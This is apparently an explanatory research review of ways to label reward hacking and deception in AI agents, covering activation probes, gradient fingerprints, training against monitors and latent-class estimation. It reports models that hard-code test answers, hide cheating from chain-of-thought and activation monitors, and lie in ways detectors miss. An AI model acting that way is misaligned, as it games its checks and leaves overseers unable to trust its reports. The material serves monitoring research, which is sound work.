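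Raising the threshold helps. If doing so cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the recall to 60%, the middle row would have 60 correct flags and about 10 false ones. But a rate of 0.1% is only one false flag in 1,000 honest episodes, so the developer would need a far larger set to measure it. All of those episodes would have to be honest, and the developer can't establish that from a clean chain of thought.

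### Probes after the text monitor has failed

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether probes still work once a model has learned to fool a monitor that reads its reasoning. The researchers trained open models on a reward that combined task success with the monitor's verdict. As with OpenAI's coding agents, the models kept cheating while their reasoning came to look harmless.

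This happened in two environments. One used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python exercises that a model can also solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, only a hack could earn the reward. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the task reward and the monitor's reward always conflict in Largest Island, whereas in MBPP they conflict only on problems the model can't solve.

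The study says researchers had previously shown obfuscation only on closed systems. But Anwar and colleagues also produced it on MBPP with an open model, and they repeated the experiment using Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor instead of a copy of the Qwen model they were training. The Llama monitor seemed to reject some plausible reasoning that the Qwen monitor accepted. The runs still ended with reasonable-looking chains of thought next to hacked code, so the effect doesn't depend on one company's training setup or on what one monitor fails to catch.

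The new result in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* is that linear probes of the activations at the reasoning tokens still detected hacks with high recall after the model had fooled the monitor. The reasoning text no longer revealed the hacks by then. This is the most direct evidence that activations could supply a label where the chain of thought can't.

A label source needs a low false positive rate as well as high recall, since a probe that flags every episode has a recall of 100%. When the probe is trained also matters. If a probe trained while the model cheats openly keeps working after the model starts to hide its cheating, labels from the open period are enough. If the developer has to train a new probe on hidden cheating, its success shows that the information is still in the activations, but somebody must first label those episodes in another way. In Largest Island, the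 reward provides such a label because no honest attempt can earn it. A probe there could therefore succeed by recognising anything that correlates with earning the reward. MBPP is the harder test because honest programs can also pass.

The study also found that hacking makes the activations in the reasoning diverge from those in the answer. A probe trained on one may therefore not work on the other, and a developer would need to test it separately on each.

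A probe can't establish that the model "still knows". *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned models needs stronger evidence, points out that probes may pick up statistical regularities in the activations rather than the features a model uses in its computation. That might not matter for labelling as long as the regularity holds, but it becomes a problem if the regularity is an accident of the training data.

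### A probe is only as independent as its labels

A probe that reads the model's internal activations still depends on the chain of thought if its training labels came from there. It can fit those labels by detecting the activations that go with writing down a plan to cheat, and those activations may disappear when the model stops writing its plans down.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) got their labels from instructions. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, they trained probes on the activations of models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model might deceive without being told to. In one such scenario, used by several teams, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie.

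These labels record what the model was told to do, and a model that follows the instruction may only be role-playing. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider trading test, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona and the model might not believe it is deceiving anyone real.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) defends labels of this type. It found that the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. It argues that the contrast between an honest and a dishonest instruction captures the intent to deceive, which is the same whatever the model is lying about. The figures suggest that these probes aren't just learning facts about one subject, but they would look the same if the probes had learned to recognise that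 someone had told the model to deceive. An agent that finds a shortcut by itself has no such instruction for the probes to detect.

Probes trained on lies may also miss cheating that involves no false statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes, including two from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and found that they differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and another on 129,776 responses. The study notes that some probes presented as deception detectors have in effect been trained on lies. An agent that submits a program with three answers copied into it hasn't made a false statement, so even a perfect lie detector could fail to flag it.

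Wilhelm and colleagues labeled text by which version of a model wrote it, a label closer to reward hacking. They fine-tuned one version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weak scoring rules, and another on ordinary instructions. The probe learned to tell the two versions' activations apart. These labels take almost no work to produce, but they mark everything the first version writes as a hack, and the versions will also differ in style, length and whatever else their training data changed.

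To test whether the probe had learned something more general, Wilhelm and colleagues trained further versions of the models on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The probe had seen none of these versions, and its average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples. But the score could still reflect how much of the dataset a model has absorbed, rather than whether a particular answer is a hack. Their comparison with GPT-4o, which judged the answers themselves, is more direct evidence about single episodes. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, the probe's F1 score ranged across model families from 0.76 to 0.91 for versions trained on 5% hacking examples, and from 0.78 to 0.96 for those trained only on hacks. However, GPT-4o's verdicts are outcome labels, so they have the limits of any judgment based on the output.

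Jiang and colleagues' attempt labels avoid differences between model versions because all the episodes came from one agent. But the labels record what the agent did, so an agent that misread its instruction gets the same label as one that was pursuing the score.

Another option is to find out what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses falsehoods that nobody could detect from the transcript alone. It first asked a model multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept those the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. It then added a hint towards another answer and sampled up to 16 responses to each question, until it had one that gave the earlier answer and one that didn't. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. Both responses in a pair come from the same prompt, so the presence of the hint can't explain a difference in the probe's scores.

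The study concludes that probes detect deception that models don't state. Its labels assume that the hint didn't change what the model believed, but prompts can do that, as in the experiment where Gemini seems to have come to believe that it was Qwen. In each pair, the "deceptive" response is also the one that gave in to the pressure, so a probe that detects giving in rather than deception would also score well.

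Some labelled episodes are off-policy data, meaning that the text comes from another model or from an earlier version of the one the developer wants to monitor. Jiang and colleagues cite *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (Kirch and colleagues, 2025) as a reason to question whether probes trained on such data still work as an agent changes. Instructed lies have a similar problem, since the model might never have produced them unprompted. The classifier described in the previous section recognised instructed lies but missed most uninstructed ones.

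### Intent, act or topic

A probe can achieve an excellent AUC without detecting intent. Suppose three probes all have an excellent AUC on a dataset in which agents either write an honest calendar function or copy the test answers to raise their score. One probe detects that the agent is thinking about the test answers, another detects that it is copying them, and only the third detects the aim of raising the score. The table shows how each probe classifies the original cheat and four other episodes.

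| Episode | Topic probe | Act probe | Intent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, written for the score | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Considers copying, then writes a proper function | Flags | Clears | Clears |
| Misread instruction, supplies a table in good faith | Flags | Flags | Clears |
| Leap-year rule left out because no test covers it | Clears | Clears | Flags |
| Leap-year bug | Clears | Clears | Clears |

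The episodes in the three middle rows distinguish the probes, but an ordinary dataset contains few of them or labels them by the act. A developer could find honest misreadings with the full-marks experiment from the previous section. A probe that flags these misreadings is detecting the act or the topic rather than the intent.

*Position* applied this kind of test to the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using honest conversations that share surface features with deception. In some, the user asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers only, so nobody could be misled. In others, the model played a persona with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant, translated a deceptive line, or recited one as an actor rehearsing a scene. The probes often had high false positive rates on these conversations. They seem to respond to falsehood or to the framing of the text rather than an intent to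 mislead. An equivalent test for reward hacking would have an agent explain a known exploit, translate a comment about one, or review someone else's hard-coded program.

A much easier control is to train a simple text classifier on the same labels. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for studying chains of thought. A GPT-5.2 monitor did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of cases in these tasks. They tried several types of probe and a classifier that only counts how often words appear, and both approaches often did better than language models that had seen few or no labelled examples. So a probe that beats a language-model monitor hasn't necessarily found anything beyond the words, since it may just have had more training data. The word-count classifier shows how well a method can do with training data and word counts alone.

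Sometimes the output text is enough to identify a hack. In a small experiment, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple maths problems with a planted loophole in the checker. Probes detected the hack almost perfectly on new examples, but searching the output worked equally well because the hack was just a value copied from the prompt. A useful comparison of probes with a text classifier therefore needs episodes that the classifier gets wrong. If the probe gets those right, it must be using information that the word counts don't capture.

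A more demanding control is steering, which means adding the direction that a probe has learned to the activations while the model is writing. If this makes the model cheat more, the direction plays some part in the behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* tested steering for deception and found that a direction that is good for recognising deception may not change it. A probe that uses such a direction could still give correct labels, but the developer would have less reason to expect them to stay correct when the situation changes.

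Even a probe that detects something like knowing concealment would miss some intentional cheating. The title of *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* describes this gap, since a liar acts against what it believes and a fanatic sees nothing to hide. An agent that has come to treat hard-coding as the normal way to pass tests still does it to raise its score, so the hard-coding is intentional under Ward and colleagues' definition. But its activations may show no conflict between what it is doing and what it takes the task to be. Training that rewards the same hack thousands of times could easily produce this result.

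### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a different internal signal and need far fewer labels. For each chain of thought, they compute a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make that text more likely after its prompt. They expect a solution that the model worked out to give a different gradient from one built around a leaked answer, even if both read equally well.

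A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the GRIFT method has to shrink it. GRIFT picks the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, attaches a small set of extra parameters to each, and computes the gradient only for these parameters. It then uses a fixed random matrix to compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and scales the resulting vector to a standard length to get the episode's fingerprint.

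A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups without using any labels. A language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 episodes closest to the centre of each group, and the group with more honest-looking episodes becomes the "honest" one. For an episode whose squared distances to the two centres are *d*_honest and *d*_hack, the score is

*S* = exp(−*d*_hack) / [exp(−*d*_honest) + exp(−*d*_hack)].

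If an episode is at 0.4 from the hacking centre and 1.2 from the honest one, its score is about 0.69.

The researchers tested GRIFT on small models and three tasks. In the maths and coding tasks, the prompt leaked the answer, and the researchers checked whether the model was hacking by swapping in a wrong hint. The tests of TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short, used the same check. On coding, GRIFT's F1 score was around 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE and about 10% for a chain-of-thought monitor. On maths, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest stages of training, when TRACE reached at most 53% and the chain-of-thought monitor 43%.

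The third task, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, is less relevant to intent. Guessing was the loophole, and GPT-5 labelled a correct answer as a hack if the written reasoning didn't support it. That label comes from the chain of thought, and a lucky guess after a sincere but muddled attempt would count as a hack.

GRIFT also depends on the chain of thought when the language model judges which of the two groups is honest. On the coding task, this judge labeled as honest 94–100% of the examples it read from the "honest" group, while swapping the hints put the true share at 55–59%. The true share in the other group was below 10%, so the judge still ranked the groups correctly, which is all GRIFT requires. If a model hid its hacks well enough, the judge might get the order wrong, which would reverse every label. A developer could prevent this by swapping hints for the 32 sample episodes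 instead of having the judge read them. Wang, Pham and colleagues mention such tests as an alternative, although someone has to suspect the loophole first.

GRIFT would probably also work poorly when cheating is rare. Its accuracy fell once more than about 90% of the episodes were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. If only 1% were hacks, the two groups might reflect some unrelated difference between episodes.

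On the maths task, GRIFT did better at most stages of training than a linear classifier trained on activations from the same layers. But it is much slower. It took a reported average of 2.8 minutes per episode, so labelling 1,000 episodes one after another would take about 47 hours. GRIFT is therefore better suited to selecting a modest set of training examples than to monitoring an agent as it works.

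The researchers used GRIFT this way too. They stopped training before hacking became dominant and kept the rewarded answers that GRIFT rated honest. On the maths problems, 88% of the answers GRIFT kept passed the swapped-hint test, against 71% of those TRACE kept. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection raised the share of problems the model truly solved from 30.5% to 37.1%, while a model trained without any loophole solved 48.4%. If GRIFT's selection were used to train a monitor, the 12% of answers that failed the test would be labelled "honest".

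## Do independent labels stay accurate once a model is trained on them?

Researchers have tested most independent labels on models whose training did not reward making the labels wrong. Training can reward this once a developer puts the labels, or a monitor trained on them, into the reward. OpenAI's coding agents stopped writing down their plans because the reward favoured chains of thought that looked innocent, and training can make any other signal in the reward inaccurate in the same way. Models can learn to evade activation monitors as well as monitors that read text.

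A monitor gives low scores to episodes where the agent is honest and to episodes where the agent cheats undetected. If high scores reduce the model's reward, training makes both kinds of episode more likely. A low score then becomes weaker evidence of honesty, just as an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence once a model hides its aim.

Training against a monitor can also make a model honest, and researchers have run several experiments to find which conditions favour each result.

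### How much the detector has to catch

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on labels that came partly from a lie detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, the chief financial officer of an app company asks the company's AI system whether anything unusual has happened. The system's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the deceptive answer denies any incident. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the information in the conversation, so the label doesn't record why a model gave that answer.

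The detector was an activation probe trained on 5% of the data, with correct labels. Cundy and Gleave used it to label the rest, imitating a company whose cheap reviewers prefer a lie unless the detector alerts them. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If a lie is worth *v*, the simulated reviewers preferred it to the truth with probability

e^*v* / (e^*v* + e^1).

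This is about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one (the paper gives 5% for the second, which doesn't follow from its formula). The researchers then trained models on these preferences, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained models lied. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

When Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, the models lied over 85% of the time once the detector's recall fell below about 70%, because they had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. In one run, a detector with a recall of 57% produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers. With a recall of 95%, the model lied in 8%. Even a poor detector should make honesty the better strategy if the model can't predict which lies will be caught. By a rough calculation, a lie then earns 2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r* points on average, where *r* is the recall, which is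 less than the 1 point for the truth whenever *r* is above a third.

The training algorithm also affected how often models lied. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs rather than the model's own attempts, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with the highest rewards, whereas DPO uses only one pair per prompt, which makes it harder to learn which lies evade the detector. GRPO generally produced more deception at the same recall when its reward model had better information about the true rewards, which fits this explanation.

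The detector could still distinguish some lies from honest answers after the model had learned to evade it. In the run with 57% recall, nearly all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but also flagged more honest answers.

### Regularisation and the size of the penalty

The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference version, had a large effect on how often models lied when the lie detector was weak. When the detector's recall was about 70%, Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models almost never lied under a strong penalty, but about 90% of their answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05. The penalty mattered much less when recall was about 90%.

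*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, 2026), presented at ICML, investigated the same question for reward hacking. According to the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the study trained models on coding tasks where they learn on their own to hard-code the test answers, and penalised them using probes trained to detect deception in other settings. Some models became honest, while others kept hacking without triggering the probe. Models became honest when the KL penalty and the probe penalty were both high enough. Zhou and Tao (2026) add in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that hacking and evasion were common in the *Atlas* when β was only 0.0001.

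The earlier example with made-up rewards shows why both penalties may have to be high. A hack earned 1 point and an honest attempt 0.3 on average, so honest work scored higher than open hacking only if the penalty for a detected hack was above 0.7. Suppose honest work and open hacking keep the model close to its starting point, but evading the probe takes it to a KL divergence of 20. Honest work then scores higher than hidden hacking only if 20β is also above 0.7, which requires a β above 0.035. At a β of 0.0001, the penalty for hiding would be only 0.002 points.

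This calculation assumes that the starting model is honest. Among the runs that Golechha and colleagues compared, those with a KL penalty had more silent hacking, possibly because the starting model was more inclined to hack silently than openly. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for frontier models, because developers are using lower and lower values of β to train reasoning models.

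### Random errors and patterned ones

Wong and colleagues tested how the kind of error a monitor makes affects training. In their coding experiments, Qwen3-4B got 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could pass without solving the problem by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. The prompt contained no instruction to do this. For each version of the experiment, they trained the model ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking.

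The real monitors included an activation probe trained on data from other tasks and a judge, Qwen3-235B, that was given a general description of reward hacking but not told about this loophole. They did no better than simulated monitors that made random errors and had 90% or even 70% accuracy.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks at first, and the other 10% all share a style it never catches. With a 3-point penalty for being caught, the average hack earns 0.8 points, but a hack in the missed style always earns 3.5. Training makes this style more common until most hacks use it, and the judge then catches almost none of them. A simulated monitor also misses 10% of hacks, but at random, so no style escapes more often than another. Some hacks still earn a reward by luck, but every style earns the same average over many episodes, so random errors do less harm than patterned ones, as they do in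 training labels.

The judge was slightly less accurate when the model added an explanation after the code. Such explanations appeared in 5% of the hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% of the hacks in runs with the judge. But their correlation with accuracy was only about −0.03, so they can explain very little of the judge's failure.

Random errors don't make a 70% accurate monitor good enough. Write *a* for the accuracy of a simulated monitor and *s* for the share of problems the model can solve honestly. If the penalty is 3 points, the average rewards are

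hack: 3.5 − 3*a*,  honest attempt: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *a*).

An honest attempt earns more than a hack only if *s*, the share of problems the model solves, is greater than 2(1 − *a*), where *a* is the monitor's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the threshold is 20%. With *s* at 0.35, the formulas give the scores that Wong and colleagues report, 0.8 points for a hack and 1.25 for an honest attempt. At 70% accuracy, the model would have to solve more than 60% of the problems. With *s* at 0.35, a hack would earn 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65. The 70% monitor still kept up with the real ones, but this mostly reflects how badly the real ones did.

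The condition also suggests that easier problems helped because they raise *s*. When Wong and colleagues mixed in enough easier problems to raise the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

### Accuracy before training and during it

Wong and colleagues also tried judges based on three other language models. All four judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

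Another probe, built from the model's own hacks in three unmonitored runs, kept hacking from taking hold when those runs were repeated with the probe as a penalty. In seven new runs, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the model still learned to evade it to some degree. A developer who looked only at the amount of hacking would have kept trusting the probe's labels even though they were becoming less accurate.

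Penalty strength again involved a trade-off. Small or infrequent penalties didn't prevent hacking. In the harshest setting, with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score and worth up to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged episodes from training instead of penalising them did less damage to the probe, but some of those runs still ended in hacking, and it brought no benefit with judges.

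They then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the thresholds, used easier problems and a more capable judge, and, for probes, dropped flagged episodes. In a medical chat where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task where the model could earn points by inventing facts, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks the model came up with during training.

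These results come from one small model that wrote no chain of thought, on tasks with loopholes the researchers already knew about. They point out that no monitor fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

### When the monitor reads zero

Zhou and Tao tested whether a falling monitor score means that a model trained against the monitor is cheating less. They used Llama-3.1-8B and short Python problems adapted from the *Atlas*. The model saw one test per problem and got its task reward for passing it. Zhou and Tao counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one of two hidden tests, which never affected the reward.

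Two of their monitors used the idea behind self-commitment latency. They cut the chain of thought short, made the model answer, and checked whether the answer matched the program it finally submitted. One monitor did this at five points, and the other only after the first quarter of the reasoning. An episode lost reward if the model settled on its program earlier than average for that problem. Before training, both monitors told cheating episodes from honest ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

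Zhou and Tao trained three times against each monitor, changing only the random seed. They then scored 128 new episodes from each trained model.

| Monitor and run | Median monitor score | Cheating | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts, first run | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts, second run | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts, third run | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut, first run | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
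| One cut, second run | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut, third run | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

In the remaining episodes, the model failed the visible test. Only the hidden tests could be used to identify the runs that had gone wrong. The median score was zero in all six runs, although the share of cheating ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Average scores didn't identify the bad runs either. With the single cut, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

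The models that mostly cheated had put off settling on an answer. In the second run with five cuts, all 128 chains of thought opened with the same general sentence about reading the tests carefully, and 119 of the 120 cheating programs were hard-coded. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their setup made a score near zero easy to reach, because the penalty always favoured attempts that committed to an answer later than the others. They think the more important result is that a model could score zero whether it cheated a little or a lot.

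Their third monitor, an activation probe, failed for a simpler reason. They had validated it on the activations at the end of the program, where it had an AUC of 0.78. During training, the software instead read the activations after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. The probe's score there was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, so the penalty had practically no effect. The models cheated in 95% to 97% of episodes in all three runs. Someone who knew only the probe's AUC and its later scores could have concluded that the penalty had worked perfectly.

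Both outcomes occurred, but three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each does. Zhou and Tao also replaced one run in which the model had collapsed into writing useless programs. The hidden tests, like other outcome checks, can also count honest mistakes as cheating. This may have happened in the third run with five cuts, where 86 of the 113 programs counted as cheating were not hard-coded to the visible test, and Zhou and Tao did not establish what they were.

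### Should developers train on monitors at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on any technique for finding out how the model reached it. He argues that training on such a technique teaches the model to defeat it, so developers lose the evidence when they most need it. His post also quotes Mikhail Samin, who connects OpenAI's results with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

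Mowshowitz extends this to indirect pressure. Suppose a developer never puts a monitor in the reward but uses it to find loopholes in the training tasks, then fixes them. The remaining loopholes will tend to be ones the monitor misses, and the model can still learn to exploit those. OpenAI raised this possibility in its work on coding agents but had found no evidence of it.

Neel Nanda, who worked on the experiments with Wong, takes the opposite view in a post quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* He argues that all training for good behaviour relies on imperfect measures of it, including ratings of a model's outputs. He therefore sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internal states, and thinks experiments should decide. Using internal states might also make some goals easier to specify, such as doing something for the right reasons.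 An intent label records something close to the model's reasons, which a scorer that sees only the output can't always determine.

Bronson Schoen objected that the main benefit of not training on internal states is having a detector that training hasn't affected. If a developer trains on them and the detector stops finding bad behaviour, the model may have learned to hide it there as well. He also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda replied that there are many ways to read a model's internal states, and that some may still work when others fail. He worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains than about using one fixed probe, because after training against a fixed probe a developer can probably still train a new one that works.

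The essay recommends training on some measures of good behaviour and saving others for evaluation. It cites Cundy and Gleave, the *Atlas* and Anthropic's experiment with two simultaneous monitors as signs that training against strong and varied monitors may be safe. Jiang and colleagues' probe penalty, which cut cheating to a few percent of passing programs, is another sign of this. But the monitors tested by Wong and colleagues and by Zhou and Tao looked adequate before training and usually failed during it.

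The essay recounts an example by Matt MacDermott of why a developer might keep a test out of training. In it, only 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers want. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer keeps the test out of training and discards every model that fails, 9% of runs produce an aligned model that passes and 9% produce a misaligned model that passes, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, and a model can easily pass without being aligned, every model passes and the chance that it is aligned stays at 10%.

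A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic for that case but disputes the general conclusion. Write *A* for "the model is aligned" and *T* for "it passes the test". Then

odds of *A* given *T* = [*P*(*T* | *A*) / *P*(*T* | not *A*)] × odds of *A*.

Training on the test reduces the ratio in brackets, but it may also increase the odds of *A* by making more models aligned. If training made the test uninformative but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% without training on the test. If the share rose only to 30%, not training on the test would be better.

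The reply also points out that discarding models is expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. Few companies could afford that for a frontier model. The runs are also unlikely to be independent. If the same people design them all, a few failures suggest that the next run will probably fail too.

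Cundy and Gleave's results fit the reply's more hopeful case, since a detector with 95% recall made models mostly honest. But a developer who has trained on every available measure can't tell that case from the one MacDermott describes. The researchers in these experiments could, because they had another way to check whether the model was lying or cheating.

### Keeping one label source out of training

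Keeping one label source out of training is therefore useful whichever side is right. A developer who trains on a probe can use hidden tests to check whether the training worked, while one who refuses to train on monitors still has to check for other causes of hiding. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of the labelling and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the first. Zhou and Tao conclude that training against a monitor requires a check on behaviour that doesn't depend on that monitor.

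The second source of labels has to fail on different episodes from the first, and using a different model as the judge may not be enough. In three of the runs trained against Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then scored the same runs with three other judges that the model had never trained against, and their accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. All four judges used the same prompt, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. A developer who held back one of these three judges to check the training judge would have been relying on labels that had also become less accurate.

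Hidden tests did better in Zhou and Tao's runs because they depend on what the program does, which no explanation can change. But failing a hidden test does not always mean the model cheated. In *HACKTRACE*, the tests mostly flagged honest mistakes once a penalty had made cheating rare.

A held-back source of labels can also become less informative even if it is never used in the reward. In MacDermott's example, the developer uses the test only to accept or reject finished models, which leaves the test as informative as before. In practice, a developer whose model fails will probably look at the failures, change the training and try again. If the changes target those failures, later models may pass for that reason alone. This pressure is much weaker than a reward applied over thousands of episodes, but it grows with each round of changes and retesting.

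Even a label source that was not used in training gives limited assurance if aligned models are rare. If only 1% of runs produced an aligned model, a model that passed the same test would have about an 8% chance of being aligned.

Tests that rerun the agent in a changed situation are good candidates for holding back from training. They take too much compute to run on every training episode, but a developer can check whether the other labels are still accurate by running them on only a sample.

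## How can several imperfect label sources be combined and checked?

A developer with several label sources can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any episode's true label. The estimates are right only if the sources make mistakes independently. Sources that depend on what the model writes about its own aims probably make related mistakes, so the estimates can be badly wrong even when they appear to fit the data perfectly.

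### Estimating accuracy without true labels

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to combine patient records from several observers who make mistakes, when the true answer may be unknown. The algorithm starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority verdict. It uses the guesses to estimate how often each observer is wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

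For intent labels, let π be the share of episodes in which the model means to cheat, *s*ᵢ the recall of source *i* and *f*ᵢ its false positive rate. Suppose the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the true intent, one source's verdict tells you nothing more about another's. Then the share of episodes that all three of three sources flag is

π *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − π) *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

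Three sources can produce eight patterns of verdicts. Each has a formula like this one, with 1 − *s* and 1 − *f* in place of *s* and *f* for any source that doesn't flag the episode. The eight shares add up to 1, so the developer observes seven independent numbers and has seven unknowns to estimate (π, three recalls and three false positive rates).

Two sources give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* points out that, for a model of this form, the data can't determine the unknowns uniquely. Two sources that agree 90% of the time could both be accurate or share most of their mistakes.

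Hui and Walter (1980) found a method that needs only two tests, which veterinary researchers now use for animal diseases that have no perfect test. They apply both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. This gives six independent numbers for six unknowns, provided that each test is equally accurate in both populations and the tests err independently. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, *R* tests require at least *R* / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, which is 2 for two tests and 1 for three.

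Episodes from before and after a round of training would be a poor choice for the two populations, because training can make a label less accurate, especially a trace label. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. Running the same model with and without guaranteed full marks would be a better choice, although an agent that is sure of full marks may write code more carelessly, which would make the outcome check less accurate.

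### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 episodes and the model means to cheat in 2,000 of them. The outcome check flags 80% of the cheating episodes and 10% of the honest ones, a probe flags 90% and 5%, and the trace label flags 50% and 5%. The three sources' errors are independent. The developer sees only the first four columns of the table.

| Outcome check | Probe | Trace label | Episodes | Cheating | Chance of cheating |
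|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Flags | 722 | 720 | 99.7% |
| Flags | Flags | Clears | 758 | 720 | 95% |
| Flags | Clears | Flags | 118 | 80 | 68% |
| Flags | Clears | Clears | 802 | 80 | 10% |
| Clears | Flags | Flags | 198 | 180 | 91% |
| Clears | Flags | Clears | 522 | 180 | 34% |
| Clears | Clears | Flags | 362 | 20 | 6% |
| Clears | Clears | Clears | 6,518 | 20 | 0.3% |

With three sources, the developer can recover the hidden columns by hand. The covariance of two sources is the share of episodes that both flag, minus the product of the shares that each one flags. The outcome check flags 24% of episodes, the probe flags 22%, and both flag 14.8%. Their covariance is therefore 0.148 − 0.24 × 0.22 = 0.0952. The covariance is 0.0504 for the outcome check and the trace label, and 0.0612 for the probe and the trace label.

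If the errors are independent, each covariance equals π(1 − π) times the product of the two sources' gaps, where a source's gap is *d* = *s* − *f*. Multiplying the outcome check's two covariances and dividing by the third leaves only its own gap:

0.0952 × 0.0504 / 0.0612 = π(1 − π) *d*² = 0.0784.

To find π, the developer takes each source's verdict (1 or 0) minus its average, multiplies the three results and averages the product over all episodes. This average, *m*, is 0.0257. The square of *m*, divided by the product of the three covariances, equals 1 / [π(1 − π)] − 4. The ratio here is 2.25, so π(1 − π) is 0.16 and π is either 0.2 or 0.8. Both values fit because swapping the names "cheating" and "honest" doesn't change the data. The developer picks 0.2, the value at which the sources flag cheating episodes more often than honest ones. The outcome check's gap is then 0.7, which gives a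 recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

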